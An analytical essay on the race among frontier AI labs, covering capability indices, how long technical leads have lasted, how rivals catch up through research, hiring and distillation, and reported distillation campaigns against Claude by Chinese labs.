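# How a frontier AI company could escape the arms race: new model classes, efficiency breakthroughs and distribution channels

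## The race among frontier AI companies and what escaping it would mean

A frontier AI company, or frontier lab, trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. Most people count OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as frontier labs, and Meta, SpaceX and several Chinese companies are trying to join them or keep their place among them. The largest labs spend tens of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centers, and their rivals usually match the resulting models within months. Journalists and investors describe this contest as a race, and some call it an arms race. Investors want to know whether any company can escape it, because otherwise the spending may never lead to secure profits. People who worry about safety want to know too, because a company that nobody can catch could slow down without losing its lead.

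### Making and selling a frontier model

Today's models are neural networks, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build one in stages. They first collect text, images and audio from across the internet and remove duplicates and harmful material. In the next stage, pretraining, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the network gets one wrong. For a language model, this mostly means guessing the next word. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The total number of calculations involved is called training compute.

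OpenAI tracks the quality of its pretrained models by their log-perplexity, the average of −log *p* over a body of text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A lower number means the model predicts the text better. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, reads OpenAI's chart as showing a fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026. The drop in 2026 was about five times the drop over the previous three years.

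After pretraining, developers refine the model, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training process rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. Human raters can judge the answers, but in mathematics and programming a computer can often check them instead. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models to work through a problem at length before answering. Models trained this way are called reasoning models.

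Inference, which means running the trained model to answer a request, costs money every time. Reasoning models need more computation per request because they work through intermediate steps. A lab therefore pays a large sum for training before it has sold anything, then pays inference costs that grow with use.

Labs sell access to their models in two main ways. Individuals subscribe to a chat app or a coding tool; Anthropic's Claude Pro, for example, costs $20 a month. Software developers pay for an API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send requests to the model. The lab bills them by the token, which is a word or part of one. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* ranks the API as Anthropic's largest channel by revenue and says big customers can sign fixed-rate contracts for reserved capacity. Developers can also get Claude through the cloud services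 of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to the research firm Sacra.

The mix of customers differs a good deal between labs. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from business products, according to City AM's June article *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. OpenAI grew around a consumer app, ChatGPT, which had 800 to 900 million weekly users, only 5% of whom paid, according to the technology analyst Benedict Evans in *How will OpenAI compete?* (2026).

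*Unit economics vs the singularity*, a forum essay, argues that AI labs' customers can easily switch supplier, so a lab that is not the cheapest has to be the best. It contrasts the labs with sellers of ordinary business software, who typically keep 20–30% of revenue as operating profit and benefit from high switching costs, meaning the time, money or data a customer loses by changing supplier.

### The competitors in December 2026

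- Anthropic makes the Claude models and leads on revenue, with about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 against OpenAI's $10 billion. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, also credits it with 55% of what businesses spend on API access to language models. It sold shares to the public in November.
- OpenAI makes ChatGPT, which still has the largest consumer following. Its best public model ties with Anthropic's, at about 174, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. It remains privately owned.
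- Google makes Gemini, and it owns its own AI chips, a cloud business, the leading search engine and a phone platform. In October it led a ranking of the answers people prefer, while Anthropic led a separate index of model intelligence, as Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, noted.
- Meta spent fourteen months rebuilding its AI work from the ground up. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents the October model of that name as a frontier model, and the company can put it in front of billions of users. Pejic still thinks Meta's models lack clout in the market.
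- SpaceX, which now houses Elon Musk's AI company xAI, makes Grok. Musk told staff in November that they were falling behind, according to a New York Times story that Faisal (2026), in *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*, relays. More than half of SpaceX's revenue now comes from renting computing power to Anthropic and Google.
- The leading Chinese labs include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax. They have mostly released open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run, and these have won users but not much money: Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined.

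Observers disagree on how many of these companies are in contention. *The Warring States Period*, an investor's essay from mid-2026, counted five credible players in the United States alone. Benaich counted three in October. In late November, Parekh saw only two, Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight days later Pejic also saw two, but named Anthropic and Google. The counts differ partly because the observers weigh different things. Parekh compares current model scores, revenue and valuations, whereas Pejic cares more about who can keep raising money and reaching customers. All four observers include Anthropic, but each also puts at least one rival level with it or close behind.

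### Why it resembles an arms race

In an arms race, each side buys weapons mainly because the other does, and both can end up poorer without being any safer. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes the AI version in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*. In his account, each model, viewed as its own company, may well earn back its training cost. But a lab that does not immediately train a bigger and more expensive successor stops making money after about three months.

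In those three months, rivals release an equally good model and charge less for it. They can develop it through their own research, or partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A lab that hasn't improved its model loses customers and the revenue it needs to develop the next one. What one lab spends therefore becomes roughly the minimum that the others have to spend. *The Warring States Period* uses "arms race" to mean that every credible contender has to finance its own capacity for training and inference.

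Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's president testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports. Yet the two companies' best public models have the same score and, as Parekh points out, the same list price.

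Pejic says that cash often translates linearly into model quality, which seems too strong, at least for the ranking of the top companies. Estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* imply that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in computing power in 2025, yet less than a year later the two were tied in model quality. Evans asks whether the spending buys a competitive advantage or just a seat at the table. So far, it seems to help companies keep up more than it helps them get ahead.

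The AI race differs from an arms race in that models, unlike missiles, bring in revenue that can pay for the next round. Companies can also decline to compete. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) reports that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon have both said publicly that they are comfortable with others leading at the frontier. Both companies own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and would be happy to route customers to whichever model suits the job. SpaceX seems to be moving in the same direction.

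The companies could also slow down together. In August, Siegler compared the mood at the frontier to a caution flag in motor racing, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back and OpenAI had paused development of some models over safety problems. But they had no formal agreement, and without one the pressure to race returns. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus a US company files before selling shares to the public, to mean that the whole industry would have to slow down and that Anthropic will not do so alone.

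### What counts as escape

For the labs' investors, escaping the race means staying at the frontier without having to compete so hard. A company that drops out has stopped racing, but it hasn't escaped in this sense.

A company's *lead* is the time by which its best model is ahead of its rivals' best. A *lasting lead* is one that survives the rivals' best response, so that the leader can set its own pace and prices. That response includes everything a well-funded competitor would try, such as copying the method, hiring away the people who know it, buying more chips, distilling the leader's model and selling at a loss.

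Suppose there are only two labs, Alder and Birch. In January Alder releases a model that Birch needs six months to match. Alder takes 70% of the market and makes a profit. Birch hires a few of Alder's researchers, buys chips, trains on Alder's outputs, and by July has an equally good model at a lower price. If Alder has no successor ready, its customers start to leave. Alder therefore could not have stopped developing new models at any point, even when it had a head start, a high market share and a profit.

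With one change to this example, Alder's lead becomes a lasting one. Its model now keeps learning from the work its customers give it, and Birch, which has few customers, cannot buy that experience anywhere. Birch doubles its spending and again reaches Alder's January level in July, but by then Alder has reached a level that Birch will not match until the following March. The lead has grown from six months to eight. Alder can skip a training run or raise its prices because its customers have no better alternative.

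Companies have led in technology or consumer use without escaping the race. Google developed much of the technology behind language models in-house, but Siegler recalls that it was unprepared when the race began. Pejic sees ChatGPT's dominance among consumers shrinking fast.

Anthropic comes closest to looking secure, but even it does not believe it can set its own pace. Mowshowitz calls it profitable, citing a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and $131 billion in hand. Pejic's comparison of the third quarter uses a different measure and shows operating losses at both Anthropic and OpenAI, with OpenAI's 24 times larger. Anthropic has also committed to roughly $800 billion of future computing, and Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI.

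One possible objection to the definition is that a lab needs to stay ahead and shouldn't be expected to have a defensible position, as Nicolas (2026) argues in *The moat is moot*. OpenAI and Anthropic release new models about every eight weeks, while open-weight models take around four months to catch up, so the labs are already selling something better by the time a cheap equivalent arrives. In October, closed models cost 6.2 times as much per token as open ones on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, but still accounted for 72% of spending there.

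This is a persuasive explanation of why the leading labs can charge what they do, but it does not describe an escape from the race. The premium lasts only while the lab keeps releasing models at that rate, and it separates OpenAI and Anthropic from the open-weight labs rather than from each other.

### The proposed routes

Evans sees no mechanism today that would give one lab a lead others could never match. He names some developments that could change this, and other writers add more. These fall into five groups.

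- A new class of model. Evans's main candidate is continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from use after its initial training. It could create a network effect, where a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it.
- A large gain in efficiency. *The Warring States Period* lists cost among the advantages labs will have to build if no model stays ahead for long; a lab with far lower costs could undercut its rivals, or train more for the same money.
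- Control of distribution, meaning the channels through which people get AI. Pejic makes this case for Google, which can put Gemini into products that people already use.
- Keeping the strongest models private. Abramovitch (2026), in *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, suggests that labs could use their models internally to start and run companies of their own.
- AI that speeds up AI research. *The Warring States Period* argues that the first lab to achieve meaningful recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the AI that does the next round of improvement, would draw in capital and talent and so extend its lead. Anthropic's prospectus calls this "closing the loop", and Mowshowitz takes it to be the core of the company's business plan.

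This grouping sorts arguments that were made separately and for different purposes, and it is not an established theory. Some of the arguments concern profit rather than a lead over rivals. In Abramovitch's, for example, a lab could earn a great deal from companies of its own while a rival's models were just as good. The groups also overlap. A model that learns from use would gain most at a company that already has many users, and a lab whose AI does its research might well use the first gains to improve efficiency.

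## How long technical leads have lasted

A lead is measured in time, so measuring one requires a score that can compare models released years apart. A single benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) does this badly, because old benchmarks are too easy for today's models and new ones would have been too hard for earlier models. Much of what we know about past leads therefore relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on more than 50 benchmarks.

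### How the index works

Epoch AI bases the ECI on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by Ho and colleagues. The method is a form of item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which measures how sharply scores on it rise with capability. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then

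score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 140 should score about 12% on it, a model at 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 88% and one at 170 should score 98%.

Starting with only the actual scores, a program adjusts every capability, difficulty and slope together until the expected scores match the actual ones as closely as possible. Two models that never took the same test can still be placed on the same scale, as long as other models link the tests they took.

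The fit doesn't determine the scale's zero or the size of a point. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty, for example, changes no expected score. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The best public models of November 2026 score about 174, so they are further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Who has led, and for how long

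OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and no model beat its score until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did so 352 days later. According to Epoch AI, 17 models took the top spot between then and June 2026, and half of them kept it for about seven weeks or less. The six longest stays were these:

| Model | Company | Reached the top | Days at the top | Next leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) |
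| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 98 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 96 | o1 (OpenAI) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 | o1-mini (OpenAI) |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 61 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 2025 | 58 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |

The seven-week figure understates how stable the lead was, because in three of the six cases one OpenAI model replaced another. Counted by company, OpenAI led from September 2024 to March 2025, lost the lead to Google for about three weeks, and led again from April to November 2025. In total, it led for over thirteen of those fourteen months, longer than GPT-4's run.

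I don't think the record shows that OpenAI had a lasting lead, since it had to keep racing to stay first, releasing six successive leading models, and its margin was thin. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 came within about a point and a half of OpenAI's o3-pro on Epoch AI's scores.

 

Short stays at the top also reflect how often labs release models. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the recent jumps between leaders as faster but smaller than the earlier ones. If a lab ships a small improvement every two months, the lead will change often even without a breakthrough. Epoch AI also counts any increase as a change of leader, including one well within the margin of error. Counting only statistically significant changes would moderately lengthen several leads.

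One of the close changes came in June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161 against 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The news site ProPakistani reported it as Anthropic's first time on top since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Leads this small are probably best treated as ties, because Epoch AI refits the index as new models and benchmarks come in, and old scores shift a little each time. A refit put GPT-5.5 Pro back in front, at 161.29 to 161.00. Google lost a lead in the same way. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the top model on its release in February 2026 according to the scores Epoch AI used in May, but not according to the June scores.

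By October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first at 169 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166, the closest Google had come to the top since February. A month later, Anthropic and OpenAI were still level, at about 174.

### How far behind the followers are

A follower's *lag* on a given date is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current score. For example, the Chinese labs were six months behind on May 19, 2026, when Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max, which scores 153.19 in Epoch AI's table. The frontier had first reached that level on November 18, 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro (153.43). No Chinese model released in the four weeks after Qwen3.7-Max scored higher, so by mid-June the lag had grown to nearly seven months.

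Epoch AI reports a shorter lag for open-weight models. It averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months between January and late May 2026. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so it would be odd if they were two months closer to the frontier than Chinese models in general.

The difference comes from the method. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. The open model only had to be close enough that the older leader was not clearly better. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months, the same as the Chinese figure above.

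The newest comparison covers only cybersecurity. In October 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese lab Zhipu, scored 160 on a version of the index built from security tests. Mantell and Stewart place that score between those of GPT-5.4, released in March, and GPT-5.5, released in April, which implies a lag of six to seven months. They warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

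Gaps in points can also be converted into months. The average open-weight gap in early 2026 was 8 points, and Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by about 15.5 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, 8 points is a little over six months, which agrees with the strict lag and not with the four-month headline figure.

Even with a strict definition, the two measures can differ, because the frontier rises in steps while the conversion assumes a straight line. If Qwen3.7-Max had scored 153.5 instead of 153.19, it would have passed Gemini 3 Pro, and its lag would have been counted from the next step, OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2 on December 11. That would have made the lag 23 days shorter. The conversion also depends on the speed of the frontier, which rose from about 155 in December 2025 to 174 in November 2026, or roughly 20 points a year. At that rate, 8 points is less than five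 months.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) object to fitting a single trend line through all these years. They argue that people design each benchmark to distinguish the models of the day, then lose interest in it once labs have improved so much that nearly all of them score well. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and test each era's models on that era's benchmarks. The early scaling benchmarks included grade-school word problems and single-function programming exercises.

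On this view, a frontier lab begins each era with a model well ahead of the rest, and other labs then work out what it did and close the gap, partly through distillation. Cloutier and colleagues find that the time open models take to match the closed model that began an era has halved with each new era.

This result and Epoch AI's finding that the open-weight lag grew slightly can both be true, because the two studies time different things. Cloutier and colleagues time how long it takes to match the *first* model of an era, whereas Epoch AI measures how far open models trail the current leader. Open labs could match the first agentic model in record time and still be no closer to the leader, because the leader has kept improving. For a company hoping to escape the race, the halving is the more worrying result, because it suggests that a new kind of model gives a shorter lead than it used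 to. It is also the weaker evidence, since three eras give only two halvings and Cloutier and colleagues chose the benchmarks partly by personal taste.

### A crowded frontier with lasting differences

Why would rivals keep catching up? Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model the race as a contest. Each developer divides its spending among several capabilities, such as coding and mathematics. A production function, which differs between developers, turns the spending into capability. A developer's payoff is its average chance of beating a rival in a head-to-head comparison, minus what it spent:

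payoff = average over rivals of Σ *w*ₖ σ(*θ*ₖ − *θ*′ₖ) − cost

Here *θ*ₖ is the developer's level in capability *k*, *θ*′ₖ is the rival's level, *w*ₖ is the weight the comparison gives to that capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns a difference in level into a probability of winning.

One of their examples fits the two imaginary labs, Alder and Birch. Spending *x* on a capability produces *s* × log(1 + *x*), where *s* is the lab's skill at it. Alder has a skill of 1 in coding and ¼ in mathematics, and Birch has the reverse. The two capabilities count equally, and each unit of spending costs 1/18. In equilibrium, Alder spends one unit on coding and nothing on mathematics, because a little more spending on coding would only earn back its cost and a little spending on mathematics would earn back half. Birch does the opposite. Alder wins two-thirds of the coding comparisons and loses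 two-thirds of the mathematics ones, so the labs tie overall with quite different products.

Raman and colleagues find that gaps between developers shrink to nothing if extra spending brings diminishing returns and each developer keeps improving most where it is furthest behind. They note that competition alone doesn't guarantee this, since a gap can persist if one developer keeps outspending the others or has a method that works better at any scale. To escape the race, a company would have to break one of these conditions, for example with a method whose returns do not diminish and which rivals cannot copy.

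The leading model's advantage has been shrinking so far, judging by ratings from LM Arena, a site where people see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61% and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of separate developers within 100 points of the leader also grew by a factor of 2.4 (a model 100 points ahead wins about 64% of comparisons), so the gaps did not shrink only because the top labs released more versions of their own models.

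Developers also improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind the best rival. Each additional 10 points of gap was associated with about 4.8 points more improvement in that category at the next release. Some differences lasted, however: 29 of 104 developer-category pairs stayed on the same side of average in every quarter. Anthropic, for instance, was always weaker in English than expected from its overall standing. Google's and Meta's models tended to be relatively strong in creative writing and relatively weak in coding and mathematics.

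Part of the narrowing in LM Arena ratings may come from who votes. People who ask everyday questions will struggle to tell two very good models apart, even if one is much better at a week-long engineering task. The ratings are probably better evidence that many models now satisfy ordinary users than that many labs are near the frontier.

Usage has also spread out. Raman and colleagues measured the effective number of developers on the OpenRouter marketplace as 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares. Four developers with equal shares count as four, but if one has 70% and the others 10% each, they count as 1.9. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers grew 2.7 times, and the same measure for individual models grew 2.4 times. But these figures are based on tokens, and most of the money spent on OpenRouter still goes to closed models. Many large customers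 also buy directly from the labs, so OpenRouter's data doesn't include those purchases.

### What capability scores miss

The indices cover only models with published test results, so they leave out models that labs keep internal. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate of the open-weight lag may be too short. Another is that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests.

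Benchmarks separate models poorly when scores approach 100%, a problem called saturation. On the imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 150, models with capabilities of 170 and 175 would score about 98% and 99%, and a few mistakes in the answer key could hide the difference. Real benchmarks now reach this point within months. At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and in September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%. That same month, the firm Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a well-known science benchmark from its index because models had saturated it, and gave more weight to private tests.

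New benchmarks restore some of the gap between models. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark built from high-value work such as chip design, finance and biology. The best model scored only 12% on it.

The way a test is run can matter more than which lab made the model. The news site EconoTimes reported in October that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with a different set-up. The choice of tests can also determine which model leads. When Astra came out, it led the ECI by two points, but Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put it five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on the firm's own index.

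A single score also doesn't show what each model is good at. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee split the ECI by subject and found Astra three points behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering, despite its overall lead. For a company that sells mainly to programmers, that gap may matter more than the overall score. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on GDPx but did badly at software engineering.

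Models with similar benchmark scores can also differ widely in the quality of their work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand. None met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied on the ECI. One employer's tasks are a narrow sample, but a gap that large suggests the two models are not interchangeable.

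The same doubt applies to the open-weight models. Cloutier and colleagues think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, another Chinese model, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that built Anthropic's revenue. But Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks in the October round of Epoch AI's work tests.

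## How rivals catch up

A lab that follows the leader can skip many of the leader's failed experiments. It learns from published research, researchers who change employers, and public hints about secret methods. Sometimes it can also train on the answers of the leader's finished model, which is called distillation.

### Papers and people

Published research gives every lab the same method on the same day. In 2017 Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. But a paper seldom includes the training data or the settings that the researchers tried and dropped, and a lab still needs chips to use the method. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), an essay on whether labs with little computing power can compete, notes that the transformer gives bigger efficiency gains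 in bigger training runs, so the labs with the most chips benefit most from it.

Researchers who change jobs bring much of what the papers omit. They know which ideas worked, which looked promising but failed, and roughly how much compute each needed. A new employer can use this knowledge almost immediately, though they can't lawfully bring code, data or weights. California, home to most of the American labs, does not enforce non-compete agreements.

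Researchers move between labs in both directions, and the richest labs can usually pay more. Early-career researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and Epoch AI still finds a roughly twofold difference after adjusting for the cost of living. Gossip also spreads most easily over short distances, so it probably does more to keep OpenAI and Anthropic, both in San Francisco, level with each other than to help a lab in Beijing.

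### Knowing that it can be done

Epoch AI describes a "four minute mile" effect in AI, in which one lab makes a breakthrough, the others realise that they could do it too, and they put a lot of effort into reproducing it. The name refers to Roger Bannister, who in May 1954 became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes. John Landy ran a faster one 46 days later.

The effect works even if nothing leaks. Suppose Birch, the follower in the earlier example, thinks an untested training method has a 10% chance of working. Trying it costs $100 million, and success would be worth $500 million. Birch would lose $50 million on average, so it doesn't try. Then Alder releases a model that could hardly exist unless something like the method worked. Birch now puts its chance of success at 70%, which makes the expected profit $250 million. Birch still doesn't know how Alder did it, but it now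 has good reason to pay for the search and to keep going if the first attempts fail.

Efforts to replicate AlphaFold 2 show how far a small team can get this way. Google DeepMind's system predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, and it far outperformed its competitors in a contest in late 2020. Outsiders knew the broad outline of its design but not the detailed architecture, the loss functions (the formulas that score a network's errors during training) or the training tricks. Within seven months, a group of academics had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, and published it on the same day DeepMind published the details of AlphaFold 2.

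RoseTTAFold reproduced the main idea of AlphaFold 2 from hints, but its predictions were less accurate. By Epoch AI's reading, it scored 80.3% on a measure of how closely predicted protein shapes match the real ones, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. The gap of about ten points was partly due to details that DeepMind had not disclosed.

A frontier lab can move much faster than a university group. Imitations quickly followed OpenAI's announcement of o1, the first reasoning model. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reimplemented the idea within about two weeks. Even if the rumour is true, OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its real head start was longer.

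### Distillation

In the strict sense, distillation trains a smaller "student" model to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next word. Rivals usually see only the teacher's written answers, so they send it many questions, keep the good responses and train their own model to produce similar ones. People now call this distillation too. It can pass on a skill such as coding even if the rival never learns how the teacher acquired it.

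Some of the best public evidence comes from a lab that did this to its own model. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to pass the abilities of its reasoning model R1 to smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI gives these scores:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
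| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME is a hard mathematics contest for high-school students, MATH is a set of mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token. The largest student has nearly as many active parameters as R1, but R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, about twenty times as many as the student.

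The 7-billion-parameter student loses less than 5 points on MATH, but 24 on AIME and 22 on GPQA. Judged by MATH alone, distillation would therefore seem to sacrifice little ability. Estimates of the compute saved also vary widely, from several-fold on GPQA to a hundredfold or more on MATH. Epoch AI finds that spread suspicious and looks for cases where the student kept most of the teacher's abilities across many subjects. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, although distillation was only part of its training. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet people preferred the larger model in only about 56% of direct comparisons.

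These cases measure different things, and the second may overstate the small model's overall ability, because OpenAI's mini models often do worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge. Several-fold savings seem plausible for a broad set of skills, but there is little evidence for any exact figure.

Distillation also doesn't replace the follower's own reinforcement learning. To handle long tasks, a model needs to practice them, make its own mistakes and recover from them, so the follower still has to build the practice environments and pay for the training.

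### Competing with a tenth of the compute

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI considers three ways a lab with far less compute could compete: invent better methods, copy the leader's methods, or train on the leader's models.

All three can make the poorer lab more efficient, but the gap narrows only if they help it more than they help the richer one. Suppose Alder has ten times Birch's compute. A published trick that doubles both labs' efficiency leaves Alder with ten times Birch's effective compute. If distillation makes Birch four times as efficient and does nothing for Alder, Alder's lead falls to two and a half times.

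The poorer lab could overtake the leader only by inventing something new. Having few chips may encourage invention, because the lab has to use them efficiently and loses less when a risky experiment fails. However, labs use most of their compute for experiments, and a lab with ten times as much can run many more of them or test ideas at a larger scale. Transformers, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, though DeepSeek has contributed important efficiency methods.

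Copying gives the poorer lab no clear relative advantage, since Alder can also read Birch's papers and hire Birch's staff. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which they presumably wouldn't do if they could learn everything they needed by copying. As a rough guide to the size of such spillovers, Epoch AI cites an economic finding that when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a company's market value rises by 2–3%. This effect is far too small to make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

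Distillation favours the follower, because the leader has no stronger rival to learn from. Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap several-fold without closing it, but acknowledges that the evidence is limited.

This is reassuring for a leader whose rivals have far less compute, but the top American labs differ by much less than a factor of ten. OpenAI has enough chips that, to match Anthropic, it only has to find out what Anthropic did and do the same.

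### How long it takes

To catch up, a rival has to notice the advance, work out the method and then run the training. Epoch AI uses three months as an illustrative length for the training.

Suppose an AI company called Alder releases a better model on March 1. Its rival Birch notices the same day, spends two months working out the method, and starts a three-month training run on May 1. Birch catches up with Alder's March model on August 1, five months after the release. If a new employee from Alder had explained the method to Birch on March 1, Birch would still have needed until June 1 to train its model.

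Alder keeps improving while Birch trains its model. At this year's pace of roughly 20 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the frontier rises about 5 points in three months, so Birch finishes its run 5 points behind even with perfect information. However many times Birch repeats this, it will match each Alder model only after Alder has moved ahead again.

In the example, Birch has as many chips as Alder. With a tenth as many, Birch would need 30 months for the same run. A fourfold efficiency gain from distillation would cut that to seven and a half months, which is slow but perhaps tolerable. A real lab would probably train a smaller model instead, or put more of its chips into the final run.

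Not every advance needs a full training run, though, because a lab can add a new skill to a model it has already pretrained. That is one reason the two-week story about reasoning models is believable. Rivals can also notice a new model almost immediately. When Anthropic released one during what it describes as a MiniMax distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

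### The accusations against Chinese labs

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The questions concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which is useful for reinforcement learning.

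By September Anthropic had named seven Chinese labs and reported much larger numbers. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives these counts for five of them:

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
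| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

In two weeks, DeepSeek had about 80 times as many exchanges with Claude as Anthropic had reported for it in February. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. Some also came from ordinary customers. Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed their own users' requests to Claude, showed those users Claude's answers and saved the exchanges for training.

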